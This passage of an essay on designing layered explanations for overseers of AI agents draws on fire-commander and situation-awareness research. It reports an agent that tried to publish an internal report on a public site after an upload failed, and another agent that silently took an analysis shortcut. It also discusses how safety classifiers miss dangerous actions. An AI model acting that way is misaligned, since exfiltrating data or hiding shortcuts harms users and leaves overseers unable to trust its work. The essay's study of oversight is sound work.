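# Designing layered explanations of AI risk around how experts judge danger

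## What overseers of AI systems have to judge, and what a layered explanation is

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. Unlike a chatbot, which only answers, an agent can run commands, edit files, browse websites and send messages to pursue a goal someone has given it. Some of those actions can destroy data or send it to the wrong place, so developers add safety systems that can stop an action before it runs. A safety intervention is any act, by such a system or by a person, that blocks, pauses, limits or escalates what an AI system is doing.

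In many cases, a person has to take over after an intervention. An overseer is someone with the task and authority to check an AI system's actions and to stop, allow or change them. The overseer reads a message about what happened, often in the middle of other work, and has to decide quickly. A layered explanation gives that message at several levels of detail. The overseer sees a few words first and can go one step further for the reasons, then another for the full record.

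Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a real case of this kind. Anthropic develops the Claude models, and its own staff use its coding agent, Claude Code. In one session, the agent tried to upload a report to an internal drive but failed. It then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but an automatic check blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next. Anthropic describes the incident in two sentences and does not report what the document contained, whether publishing it would have hurt anyone, or what the user answered, which are roughly the things the user had to work out.

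### Safety interventions in 2026, and who deals with them

The check that stopped the upload is part of auto mode, a setting in which a second AI model, the classifier, reviews the agent's riskier actions before they run. Claude Code used to send most of these actions to the user as approval requests. Users approved 97% of them, so Anthropic suspected that many people were clicking by reflex. In August 2026 the company made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, and its current documentation lists it as the default on every plan. A typical user now sees fewer messages, and a larger share of them concern something a safety system has already judged risky.

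When the classifier blocks an action, the user gets a notification and can approve the action from a list of recent blocks so that the agent can retry it. Meanwhile, the agent usually tries another approach. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the approval requests resume.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and must request approval to act outside it. OpenAI says the user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. A reviewer agent can also take the user's place, as OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains. Three consecutive denials, or ten in the last fifty reviews, interrupt the work. The user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer checks the retry too and may deny it again.

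Escalation means handing the question to someone else. In the blocked upload, the machine handed it to the user, but one person can also hand it to another. The word "overseer" covers several roles. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework from a research seminar on human oversight, distinguishes real-time oversight from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns over days or weeks, and from compliance oversight, which enforces rules and contracts. For the upload, the user is the real-time overseer. A developer who studies a month of blocks to see how many were mistaken is a systemic overseer, and a compliance officer might want to know whether any confidential file ever left the company. One person can hold several of these roles, and a user of an AI system can also be its overseer.

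*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) notes that most overseers are either experts in the field where the AI works or people trained to spot AI failures. Overseers of agents are very often programmers. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions that Anthropic sampled from its public API for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The same study found that experienced users of Claude Code let the agent run without approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newer users, but also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. Overseers who work that way have not followed every step, so they need an explanation that covers what they missed.

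### Two judgements

The user facing the blocked upload has to judge whether the block was right and what should happen now. These two judgments are easy to confuse because the user may make both with a single click.

Overseers have to judge whether the block was right, because automatic checks stop some harmless actions and miss some dangerous ones. In early 2026 figures from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 and let through 17% of 52 dangerous ones. Suppose one action in a thousand is dangerous. Out of 100,000 actions, the classifier would then block 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones, so only about one block in six would be right. The true share of dangerous actions may be quite different, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, but the example shows why a block isn't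 proof of danger.

Claude Code sometimes blocks an action without having found any danger. According to Anthropic's documentation, when the classifier fails to return a verdict, Claude Code denies the action rather than run it unreviewed. An overseer who mistakes such a denial for a warning will look for a threat that the classifier did not report.

The overseer may also know things that the classifier does not. Anthropic shows the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's commands. It leaves out the agent's own arguments and the results of its commands so that neither can lead the classifier to a bad decision. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated a vague request from the user as consent to a drastic step. The user can settle whether they consented, since someone who asked for an upload to an internal drive knows whether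 that request was meant to cover a public website.

What to do next depends on other facts. The user could repair the connection to the drive, name another internal destination, send the report by hand, or stop the work and check whether an earlier step had already published something. Even a user who is sure that the report is harmless cannot always approve the upload. Anthropic includes sending data outside among the actions that the classifier should never approve, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. A user who judges the upload correctly can still choose the wrong response. They might agree that the public site was a mistake but tell the agent to find another way to share the report, which invites a second attempt on a different public site.

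### The oversight loop and its conditions

Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a loop. The overseer monitors the AI system, assesses any risk against the goals of the oversight, decides whether to step in, and intervenes if needed. The intervention changes what the system does, and the overseer then monitors the new behavior. In their example, a radiologist notices that an AI tool has misread a scan, judges the error a risk to the patient, decides to override the tool, and corrects the report.

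The radiologist carries out every step in person. In the blocked upload, an automatic check had gone through the loop once before the user joined at the third step, deciding, perhaps without having watched any of the work. The explanation therefore has to replace the monitoring the user didn't do and include enough information for the user to redo the risk assessment.

In this framework, monitoring means detecting signals. Overseers gather cues, the observable signs that distinguish one kind of situation from another, until they have enough evidence to act. Monitoring can fail because a cue is unavailable, because the overseer does not notice it, or because the overseer misreads it, and a complete log prevents only the first of these failures.

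Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 primer based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, set four conditions for effective oversight of agents:

- Knowledge: the overseer understands what the system can do, where its limits lie and how it tends to fail.
- Observation: the overseer can see and interpret the agent's steps and assumptions as well as its final output.
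- Control: the overseer can direct the agent, for instance by limiting its tools or its access to data.
- Timely intervention: the overseer can pause, redirect, reverse or shut down the agent before errors compound.

The fourth, intervention, depends on the other three. A pause button is little use to someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to press it. Passi and Singh found that builders nevertheless put most of their effort into intervention and some into control, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent did. An explanation is an attempt at that account, so it can improve observation and, to a degree, knowledge, but it can't give an overseer authority or a working stop button.

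Even a well-worded explanation cannot keep an overseer attentive once the job has worn them out. An earlier paper, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), lists four conditions that overlap with this set: the power to change the outcome, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. Self-control includes the ability to keep paying attention, which Sterz and colleagues think a dull enough job can destroy in any normal person.

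The EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight for high-risk AI systems, covers several of the same points. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, interpret that output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system in a safe state. The article does not prescribe any form of explanation.

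It does not apply yet either. It was due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education or credit assessment, from August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed it, the National Law Review reported. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives December 2, 2027 for these systems and August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. An ordinary coding agent would probably fall outside both groups unless someone used it for a high-risk purpose.

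### The three layers

Handing over the full record does not work as an explanation of an intervention, though it would be the simplest option. Passi and Singh show why with Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, producing a raw log of 7,230 words.

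Hiding the log is no better. In the biology laboratory, an agent had to compare the speed of fruit flies with a light on and with it off, averaging over each fly and then over the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent the whole group. The result happened to fall within the accepted range, and the scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps. A summary that reported success would have been accurate about the result but would not have revealed the shortcut.

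A layered explanation keeps both the short version and the log, and puts them at different depths:

- The first layer is what the overseer reads in seconds. For the blocked upload it would state that the agent tried to put an internal report on a public site and that the action did not run.
- The reasons layer covers why the intervention happened and what may follow. Here it would mention the failed upload to the drive, the rule that the classifier applied, and who could have read the report had it gone up.
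- The record layer holds the logs and the evidence themselves: the commands, the error message from the drive, the file, the times.

Current products have parts of a layered explanation. According to Anthropic's documentation, when Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent in most sessions receives only the name of a rule as the reason, such as "Data Exfiltration". Codex returns a written rationale to its main agent. Both explanations are written for the agent, and an overseer may need something else.

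Layered presentation is older than AI agents. Software designers call it progressive disclosure. An interface shows the few options that most people need and keeps the rest one step away, so that beginners are not overwhelmed and experts can still reach everything. Privacy regulators adopted a similar idea for notices that hardly anyone read to the end. In 2004 the European Union's data protection authorities recommended privacy notices in three layers: a short notice, a condensed notice and the full legal text.

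People reading privacy notices or using settings menus seldom have to make a decision about danger within seconds, though. The proposal here is to order the layers around how experts recognise a dangerous situation. The case for it is inferred from studies of experts in other fields and experiments with other kinds of AI explanation, not from a trial in which overseers of blocked AI actions read explanations built this way.

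### Accuracy and confidence

Whether an explanation helps depends on how it changes the overseer's judgements, and a few terms distinguish the possible effects. In a hypothetical example, an overseer reviews 100 actions, of which 20 are dangerous.

| | Overseer stops the action | Overseer lets it run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Harmless actions | 8 | 72 | 80 |

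The hit rate is the share of dangerous cases that the overseer stops, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the overseer stops by mistake, here 8 of 80, or 10%. Leaving an existing block in place counts as stopping the action. Neither rate means much alone, because an overseer who stopped everything would have a hit rate and a false alarm rate of 100%. The share of correct decisions can also mislead. This overseer is right 87 times out of 100, but one who let everything run would be right 80 times and catch nothing dangerous. Real hit rates can be very low. In an experiment Anthropic ran with paid testers, people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands.

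Overreliance is accepting a system's output when that output is wrong. If a safety system had passed the five dangerous actions in the table as safe and the overseer had agreed, all five would be cases of overreliance. Any of the eight false alarms would also be a case if the overseer upheld the block. As Sterz and colleagues point out, people also make the opposite error and override a system that was right. Teaching overseers to distrust the system is therefore not a general solution.

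Calibration is the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. If the overseer in the table felt about 87% sure on average, their confidence would match their accuracy overall. If adding a fluent explanation to every case then raised their average confidence to 97% without changing the counts, the extra ten points would be false confidence, which is a rise in confidence without an equal gain in accuracy. The overseer would still miss five of the twenty dangerous actions, and would have less reason to open the record and look for them.

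## How fire commanders recognise a dangerous situation

The idea of ordering an explanation around how experts recognise danger goes back to a study of fire officers. In 1985 the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues interviewed experienced commanders for the US Army, which wanted to know how skilled people decide under extreme time pressure. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) reported in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* that the officers usually considered only one option. The team had guessed that commanders would compare just two, because they doubted that anyone at a fire could follow the method textbooks then described, which was to list the options, score each one on several criteria and pick the highest scorer.

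### What the officers reported

Twenty-six officers from seven fire departments took part. They had served for 23 years on average, and all had served for at least 12. Most interviews lasted about two hours and covered one incident that had tested the officer's command, such as a factory fire, a gas leak or a car crash. The officer first told the whole story. The interviewer then rebuilt the timeline and asked, for each turning point, what the officer had seen, what they had wanted to achieve, what else they had considered, and what someone less experienced might have done. The interviews produced 32 incident accounts with 156 decision points.

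Counting the officers' decisions was awkward because they rarely thought they had made any. According to *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*, from Klein's company ShadowBox Training, the first chief Klein interviewed said he only followed protocol, then admitted that the protocol wasn't written down. The researchers therefore counted a decision whenever the officer had at least two courses of action open, whether or not he had noticed a second one. If an officer couldn't name an alternative, the interviewer asked what a foolish novice might have done, and sometimes suggested an alternative.

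They then sorted the decisions by how the officer reached them. In 127 of the 156, or 81%, the officer recognised the situation as a familiar type and did what usually works for that type. In 18 the officer compared options, and in 11 the officer had to devise a new one because nothing familiar fitted.

Officers matched a situation to a single remembered event in only three cases. In one, a commander noticed a billboard near the roof of a burning building, remembered another billboard falling, and moved the crowd back. Otherwise, officers had been to so many similar fires that the individual cases had merged into a general type, with its usual layout, course and remedy.

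The officers chose a course of action in under a minute at 122 of the decision points. Speed doesn't prove that someone is matching, though. Leaving aside one exceptional fire, half of the ten decisions that involved comparing options also took less than a minute. These comparisons were rough, and the officers usually considered only one concern. For example, one officer had to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned down. He could use what remained of the staircase or bring in a hand ladder, and he picked the ladder because it was safer.

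### A fire outside their experience

The exceptional fire broke out at an oil pumping station in midwinter, with a wind chill of minus 40 degrees. A storage tank ruptured and the oil caught fire, with flames more than 50 feet high. The site had no water and very little foam. Six small-town fire departments had to work out who was in charge, and none of them had seen anything like it. The fire took a week to contain, and the researchers counted it as three incidents.

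| How the officers decided | Pumping station fire | All other incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the situation to a familiar type | 10 | 117 | 127 |
| Compared options | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Constructed an option | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Total | 22 | 134 | 156 |

At the pumping station, officers made only 45% of their decisions by matching, compared with 87% in the other incidents. They made 6 of their 22 decisions in under a minute, compared with 116 of 134 in the other incidents. One commander said, "Our heads were like stone." After two days of failed attempts, the chiefs took the third day off just to plan.

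Two specialists from a company that fought fires of this size eventually solved the problem. They arrived at four in the morning, looked the site over and knew what equipment to order and where to get it. An oil company had earlier sent a team that was also called expert. That team boasted of its courage and climbed the burning tank, but had to retreat when its equipment failed.

The contrast suggests that matching depends on experience with the particular kind of situation, since long service in other fires didn't help the chiefs much. But the evidence comes from one fire, described by two officers, and that fire differed from the others in more than its novelty. The chiefs decided in groups, and Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the deliberation may reflect this. The chiefs also had more time. The researchers rated 19 of the 22 decisions as made under low or moderate time pressure,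 compared with 42 of 134 elsewhere. People who have hours to talk will probably compare more options even when they know the situation well.

This may still hold an important lesson for AI oversight. Someone with years of programming experience who has never dealt with an agent trying to publish an internal file may be in the chiefs' position, with no familiar type of situation to match it to. A short message that relies on the reader recognising the situation would then not work.

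### The recognition-primed decision model

Klein's team used the officers' accounts to build a model of recognition-primed decisions, in which an expert recognises a situation as typical, thinks of one fitting action and checks it by imagining how it would go. *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) illustrates the steps with a fire in a four-story apartment building.

The commander saw no smoke from the front. At the side of the building he found flames in the basement, climbing a laundry chute. He recognised a vertical shaft fire that had only just started, and this gave him four things:

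- Cues to look for: he needed to know how far up the chute the fire had spread.
- Expectancies: his crews should be able to get above the fire in time.
- Plausible goals: he could aim to put the fire out before it got out of control.
- A typical action: he would send crews with hoses to the first and second floors.

The crews reported that the fire had already passed the second floor. The commander walked back to the front, saw smoke coming from under the roof, and pictured the fire reaching the fourth floor and pushing smoke along the hall. He was now dealing with a different type of fire, one engulfing the whole building, and all four items changed. The goal became getting people out. The front stairway, which hadn't mattered before, was now the main escape route. He expected the fire might spread too fast for everyone to leave, so he called for more crews and began a search. Evacuation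 became the obvious thing to do once he saw the situation differently, and he never weighed it against fighting the fire.

In the simplest cases the commander acts at once. If there is time, he first imagines carrying out the action, which Klein calls mental simulation. If the action works in his imagination, he goes ahead. If he foresees a problem, he tries to modify the action, and if that fails he moves on to the next most typical one. He considers options one at a time and takes the first that will do, which may not be the best.

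In a highway rescue described by Klein and colleagues in 1988, the commander considered several options one by one in less than a minute. A woman had jumped from an overpass and was hanging face down, semi-conscious, on the supports of a road sign, while two firefighters held on to her. The standard harness attaches from the front. The commander imagined turning her over to attach it, but rejected the idea because it would endanger her and his crew. He rejected a rescue strap for the same reason, and couldn't think of another way to use it that was simple enough. Then he remembered the belts that firefighters wear on ladders, which fasten from behind. He imagined using one, and ordered it.

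The rescue succeeded partly by luck. Ladder belts are sized to fit over a firefighter's heavy coat, and the woman was slender, so she slipped through the belt as the crew lowered her and fell into the arms of a ladder crew below. The commander had found the flaw in the harness by mentally simulating the rescue, but he missed the flaw in the belt and realised only afterwards that he could have used a plain rope. His case shows that an expert can check an action carefully and still overlook a better one.

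The model also shows why a safety rule may be little help to the person who has to apply it. "If the roof is about to collapse, get out" is a good rule, but the skill lies in knowing that the roof is about to collapse. Similarly, a message that tells an overseer only which rule an agent's action broke gives them a conclusion about the situation without the means to check it.

Klein's team drew a similar lesson for computer systems that support decisions. They predicted that people under time pressure would ignore a system that offered them options, or would decide worse with it, and would do better with one that helped them understand the situation. The interviews didn't test this prediction. If it holds for AI oversight, a message should explain the situation before it offers the options "approve, deny or edit".

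### When expectancies fail

Expectancies help an expert find out that the first reading was wrong. At a fire in a plastics factory, a commander aimed his hoses at the source of the smoke. If the water was reaching the seat of the fire, where it was actually burning, the smoke should have turned whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. After about half a minute it hadn't, and he began to suspect that the fire was somewhere else. It was deeper inside, in a larger part of the building that he hadn't known about. His expectancy was useful because he knew from it what to look for and how long to wait.

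In the best-known case from the study, an officer noticed that something was wrong without being able to say what. He led a crew into a house where smoke was showing, and they found flames in a first-floor room, but spraying them with water had little effect. The officer had left the ear flaps of his mask open, as usual, and noticed that the room was very hot and oddly quiet. He didn't know why, but he ordered everyone out. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the main fire was in the basement.

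Klein and colleagues attribute the officer's sense of danger, which he credited to a sixth sense, to a mismatch between this fire and the ones he knew. In those fires, heat came with noise, and water brought the heat down. This fire was hot but quiet, and water didn't cool it. A fire in the basement explains all three signs, since the floor muffled the sound and kept the water away from the flames.

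The case has weaknesses as evidence. The officer was recalling an event from ten years earlier, and the researchers, rather than the officer, identified the mismatch as the cue. The report's appendix also gives a longer, messier account. The officer had sent one man outside to rest, but the others didn't know this and thought the man was missing. The officer had recognised the danger in time, but their alarm kept him inside. He was at a window asking about the man when the floor of the next room gave way, and he narrowly escaped by jumping out.

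In Klein's 1993 account of the model, when events go against what an expert expected, the expert reassesses the situation and looks for more information before choosing an action. This only works if the expert had a specific expectation. In the blocked upload described earlier, a user who believed that the agent was simply retrying a failed transfer could expect the new destination to also be internal. A public website would violate that expectation, but only if the user had formed it or the explanation had supplied it.

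### The cue checklist

To keep track of what the officers had noticed, the researchers drew up a checklist with nine headings.

| Heading | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Problem | Color, amount and toxicity of smoke; size and location of the fire; chemicals; risk of explosion; rate of change |
| Structure | Type of building, materials, special features, age |
| Problem and structure together | Seat of the fire; where it could move |
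| Weather | Temperature, moisture, wind |
| Risk to life | Direct signs of people in danger; known risks; elderly or disabled occupants |
| Risk to firefighters | Danger to the crews |
| Nature of the attack | Progress and hindrances |
| Resources | What is available, what the crews need, special needs |
| Goals | Search and rescue, fire control, protecting property |

The checklist was for coding interviews, and commanders didn't use it at fires. Klein and colleagues wanted to capture the kinds of cause that officers had learned to recognise, and they say that neither the number of headings nor the exact choice matters much. One heading, for example, combines the problem with the structure. Flames in a laundry chute are dangerous because of where the chute leads, so the commander couldn't have judged the danger from the flames or the floor plan alone.

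The interviews gave much more detail than the headings suggest. A manual might tell a commander to make sure water is reaching the seat of the fire. The plastics factory case adds what sign to watch for, which way it should change and how soon. Designers of explanations for overseers would want equally specific cues, and would have to get them from people who have dealt with misbehaving agents, because cues for burning buildings won't transfer.

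Some cues can't be put into words. At the same factory, firefighters on the roof reported that it felt spongy, which can mean that fire is burning underneath. The commander climbed up to feel it himself, because every roof feels spongy to someone inexperienced. He agreed and ordered everyone off. Officers learn the difference by walking on sound roofs and weak ones. A written explanation can direct someone's attention to a cue like this but can't teach them to perceive it.

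### What the interviews leave open

The officers described their thinking after the event, and people forget things and can't always tell why they acted as they did. Of the 32 incidents, 19 had happened within the previous year, but four were more than five years old. The researchers tried to avoid leading the officers by asking first about rules and comparisons, and looking for another account only when an officer reported neither. The officers firmly denied comparing options even when the questions invited them to say they had. This makes it less likely that they were just pleasing the interviewers, who had expected comparisons. An officer could still have briefly considered a second option and forgotten it, and the researchers would have counted that decision as a match.

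A decision point could be any moment when a novice might have acted differently, so the total included routine choices that experts make without thinking. A stricter definition would probably have lowered the share of matches.

The researchers did not formally check whether two people would code the same interview in the same way, relying instead on colleagues to read and question each other's work. They also had to infer a good deal. When an officer said that a decision was immediate, they recorded it as taking less than a minute, and they estimated time pressure largely from the timeline. The published figures also contain small inconsistencies. One table prints 132 decisions under a minute, but its columns support 122, and the text puts deliberation at the pumping station at about 59%, which doesn't match the counts. None of these changes the overall pattern.

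The times cover only the choice of an action, not the time an officer spent working out what was going on, which Klein and colleagues say was often the most important part. So the study doesn't show that experts can take in an unfamiliar scene and decide what to do in under a minute.

The most serious gap is that nobody scored whether the decisions were correct. The researchers chose officers for their rank and experience, and found errors of judgement in some of the incidents. The study therefore describes how experienced commanders say they decide, but can't show that deciding this way gives better results than comparing options would. Klein's team wrote, "we do not present our data as firm evidence supporting our model," and saw the interviews as a source of hypotheses.

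### Later evidence

Klein's group later compared expert fire commanders with novices, this time counting only nonroutine command decisions. According to the 1993 book by Klein and colleagues, the experts used recognition in 58% of 48 decisions and the novices in 46% of 33. The model predicts a difference in this direction, but with so few decisions a 12-point gap could easily be chance.

The drop from 81% in the first study to 58% here probably reflects the narrower choice of decisions. It suggests that experienced commanders compare options fairly often when the decision is hard. The lower figure may be the better guide for overseers of AI agents, who mostly hear about an action because it was unusual in some way. An explanation that supports only quick recognition would be inadequate in many of the cases that need the most thought.

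The same book gives figures from other fields. Army cadets in their first ten days of training as tank platoon leaders used recognition in 42% of decisions. Design engineers, who weren't under time pressure, used it in 60%, so it isn't used only in emergencies. Commanders of wildfire crews, with 24 years of experience on average, used it in 56% of decisions about fighting the fire but only 39% of decisions about matters such as whether to relieve someone of command. The book also reports a 1987 check of the coding method, which found 87% to 94% agreement between coders. This partly makes up for the lack of such a check in the original study.

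Later interviews suggest that experts rarely repeat a stored response unchanged. Okoli, Watt and colleagues (2016), in *The role of expertise in dynamic risk assessment*, interviewed 16 experienced commanders in the UK and Nigeria about difficult incidents. They classed 63% of the 65 decisions as adaptations of standard procedure, 25% as standard procedure and 12% as creative. In one adaptation, a chief saw cracks in the walls of a burning building. The fire was big enough to need a large hose, but he chose a smaller one because the heavier flow of water might have brought the building down. Another chief described his experience as a set of mental templates and said that most incidents fit one of them. "You may only have 5 or 6 templates perhaps," he said. Okoli and colleagues used the same kind of retrospective interview as Klein, so their findings also depend on how accurately commanders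 remembered the incidents.

Video recordings avoid part of that problem. Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015) studied first-person video from real incidents attended by the UK fire service. They coded the footage independently and also showed it to the commanders to help them recall what they had been thinking. The commanders departed markedly from the decision models behind their official guidance. Cardiff University, where the team worked, reports in *Improving decision-making in the emergency services* that the commanders relied on instinct and on experience of similar situations.

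*Understanding how groups make strategic decisions in emergencies* (Wilkinson, 2020) cites this footage as evidence of recognition-primed decisions at real emergencies. In the simplest form of these decisions, a commander sizes up the situation and acts on the first option. Wilkinson has published with Cohen-Hatton and Honey, so this isn't an outside assessment. Video can show that a commander acted without discussing alternatives, but the researchers still needed the commander's own account to learn whether any had come to mind. After this finding, the Cardiff team went on to train commanders in a rapid mental checklist rather than leave them to their instincts.

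A simulation by some of the same researchers comes closer to testing whether experienced commanders make the right choice. UK guidance allows commanders to set aside standard procedure in some circumstances, such as to save a life. In *Decision Making Within and Outside Standard Operating Procedures*, Butler, Bowers and colleagues (2021) put 43 commanders through two incidents. In one, five children had fallen into a sinkhole, and the guidance allowed commanders to depart from procedure, for example by lowering a firefighter before the specialist team arrived. The other was a contained fire in a high-rise apartment, where commanders had no good reason to depart from procedure.

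Ten commanders departed from procedure at the sinkhole and 23 did so at the apartment fire. Only five did what the guidance called for in both incidents, while 18 went against it in both. The commanders had an average of 16 years' experience in the role. The sinkhole also caused more acute stress, which may have pushed them towards familiar rules when the guidance allowed something else. The experiment measured agreement with guidance, not lives saved, and didn't test the recognition model directly. It does show that long experience doesn't guarantee that a commander will choose the response a situation calls for.

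## How pilots and clinicians follow a situation as it changes

The fire commanders Gary Klein studied usually arrived after something had gone wrong. Pilots and hospital staff mostly deal with normal situations and have to notice when one stops being normal, often while a machine does part of the job. Someone who lets an AI agent run for an hour and then gets a message about a blocked action is in much the same position, because they have to catch up with a situation that has been changing while they weren't watching.

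### Perception, comprehension and projection

The best-known account of how people follow a changing situation is engineer Mica Endsley's 1995 model of situation awareness. It divides awareness into three levels: perceiving what matters in a situation, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next.

*Aviation Decision Making and Situation Awareness Study* (Roth, Devorah Klein and Ernst, 2021) describes a helicopter mission that involves all three. A US Army commander was flying a small team of soldiers to a house to capture a man. Three minutes away, he saw a wall around the house that was not in the images he had studied before takeoff. The standard procedure was to land outside the wall, where there was plenty of room. But he knew that the soldiers had no ladders and would lose time climbing the wall or breaking through the gate, which would give the people inside time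 to react. Anyone on board could have seen the wall, but understanding why it mattered required knowing about the ladders, and recognizing the danger required anticipating what would happen over the next few minutes.

The wall mattered because the goal was to get in and out quickly. In Endsley's model, goals influence where people look and how they interpret what they see. So do mental models, which are a person's working knowledge of how something behaves. Attention and short-term memory hold very little, but Uhlarik and Comerford (2002) explain in *A Review of Situation Awareness Literature Relevant to Pilot Surveillance Functions* that a mental model lets someone match a few critical cues to a known pattern and fill in the gaps. Sometimes the pattern is linked to an action, and the person recalls both in a single step.

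Endsley's account is close to Klein's recognition-primed decision model and differs mainly in emphasis. Klein wanted to know how experts arrive at an action, while Endsley described the understanding that comes before it. Endsley kept that understanding separate from the choice, so in Endsley's account a pilot can understand a situation perfectly and still choose badly.

People who handle a familiar situation automatically can miss something new in it. Roth and her coauthors found that, in the main models of decision making, people search for information partly based on what they expect. A mistaken understanding can therefore last a long time, because it directs attention away from the evidence against it. For example, an overseer who mistakes a blocked upload for a routine retry has little reason to open the log.

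Watching a machine work makes this worse, because people who only monitor a task may not build up the understanding they would get from doing it by hand. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, had participants make navigation decisions with different amounts of help from an automated adviser. Under full automation, participants perceived the data about as well as the others but understood it less well, and they were slower to decide after the adviser failed. If that carries over to AI agents, showing an overseer everything the agent did would help them perceive what happened but would not fix their weaker understanding of it.

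Some AI works too fast, or handles too much data, for a person to manage directly. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) says nobody should expect the person to catch such a system's errors before they happen, though the person may still be able to switch it off or change how it behaves.

### Which level fails

*Sources of Situation Awareness Errors in Aviation* (Jones and Endsley, 1996) sorted errors from incident reports in NASA's confidential reporting system by the level at which awareness had failed. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care* (Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues, 2016) did the same with 200 cases from a German reporting system for anesthetists and found an awareness error in 163 of them.

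| Level at which awareness failed | Aviation, share of errors | Anesthesia and critical care, share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 76.3% | 46.6% |
| Comprehension | 20.3% | 38.7% |
| Projection | 3.4% | 14.7% |

Errors of perception are the most common kind in both fields. In the aviation reports, the most common single problem, about 35% of all errors, was that nobody attended to information that was available, usually because another task had distracted them.

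Hospital staff had more trouble understanding what information meant. In one German case, a nurse replacing a ketamine syringe for a patient in severe pain prepared the new one at 50 milligrams per milliliter, the usual strength for sedation, instead of the 1 milligram per milliliter ordered. The nurse had access to the order but apparently relied on the usual strength, and staff discovered the mistake at the change of shift. A display with more data would probably not have helped, because the order already gave the correct concentration.

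Some of the gap between the two columns may come from the method. When errors at several levels were linked, Schulz and colleagues counted only the most basic one, which raises the share of perception errors. Their two experts initially agreed on the level in only 67% of cases, which is 0.48 after correcting for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement. People also chose which incidents to report. The percentages are good enough to show that comprehension often fails, but I would not base a design on the exact split.

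The small share for projection also doesn't mean that people are good at forecasting. Someone who never noticed that blood pressure was falling couldn't misjudge where it was heading, so the coders would have recorded a failure of perception. In *Situation Awareness*, a commentary that strongly supports Endsley's concept, Wickens (2015) singles out projection as both important and difficult.

### Is the concept circular?

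Critics have objected to this kind of counting for decades. The psychologist John Flach warned in 1995 that researchers could reason in a circle, claiming that a pilot lost awareness because he was complacent and that they know he was complacent because he lost awareness. In 2004 Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel called situation awareness a "folk model", a common-sense label that seems to explain an accident without showing how it happened. Carsten and Vanderhaegen (2015), in *Situation awareness*, trace the dispute from there.

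Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, argues that saying an operator "lost situation awareness" mostly reflects hindsight. After an accident, anyone can find something the operator was not aware of. Losing awareness is then merely "the difference between what you knew then versus what I know now." Dekker worries most about how other people use the phrase. He describes a criminal case in which prosecutors argued that an operator had lost situation awareness and was therefore negligent in an accident that killed two people.

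Endsley reviewed the criticisms in 2015 and concluded that they rest on misunderstandings of her model. According to Carsten and Vanderhaegen, she denies that the concept implies blaming the operator and says it helps engineers find what to improve in a design.

Whether the reasoning is circular depends on how researchers measure awareness. If they ask people what they know before anything has gone wrong, for instance by freezing a simulation, they can check later whether those who knew more also performed better. The National Academies cite a review in which Endsley found 47 studies where awareness predicted performance. She was reviewing evidence for her own concept, and a count of positive studies doesn't give the size of the effect. Still, researchers couldn't run such tests if awareness were only another name for a good outcome.

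Incident reports lack that protection. Schulz and colleagues started from the critical action in each case, such as giving the wrong drug, and worked backwards to ask whether poor awareness had led to it. This is very nearly the procedure Dekker objects to. The table above is best read as showing where investigators placed the failure once they knew the outcome.

Another criticism is that Endsley treats awareness as a product, a state of knowledge inside one person's head. Some researchers instead describe it as a cycle that includes both looking and the knowledge that results. In an example from Uhlarik and Comerford, a pilot on a familiar route sees a river, remembers that there is high ground ahead, and looks north for it. The pilot then uses what they find there to decide where to look next.

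In *Broken components versus broken systems* (2015), Salmon, Walker and Stanton go further, arguing that systems rather than people lose situation awareness and that researchers should study how knowledge is spread across all the people and objects involved. Endsley replies that a display isn't aware of anything, and that a decision maker's awareness cannot include information they don't have.

The blocked upload gives some support to both views. The agent had the error message from the internal drive, the classifier had the commands, and the user knew what the original request was supposed to cover. None of the three had all of this information, and a designer who considered only what the user knew would miss what the agent and the classifier had. But the user makes the final decision, and can only use the facts that reach them. I find the system view better for deciding what information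 an explanation should collect, and Endsley's better for deciding whether the explanation has worked.

### Warnings, cautions and advisories

Aircraft designers have had to work out how to tell a busy crew about something without distracting them from everything else. The US Federal Aviation Administration's rule on flight crew alerts, section 25.1322 of its standards for large airplanes, sorts alerts by how soon the crew must know about a condition and how soon they must act.

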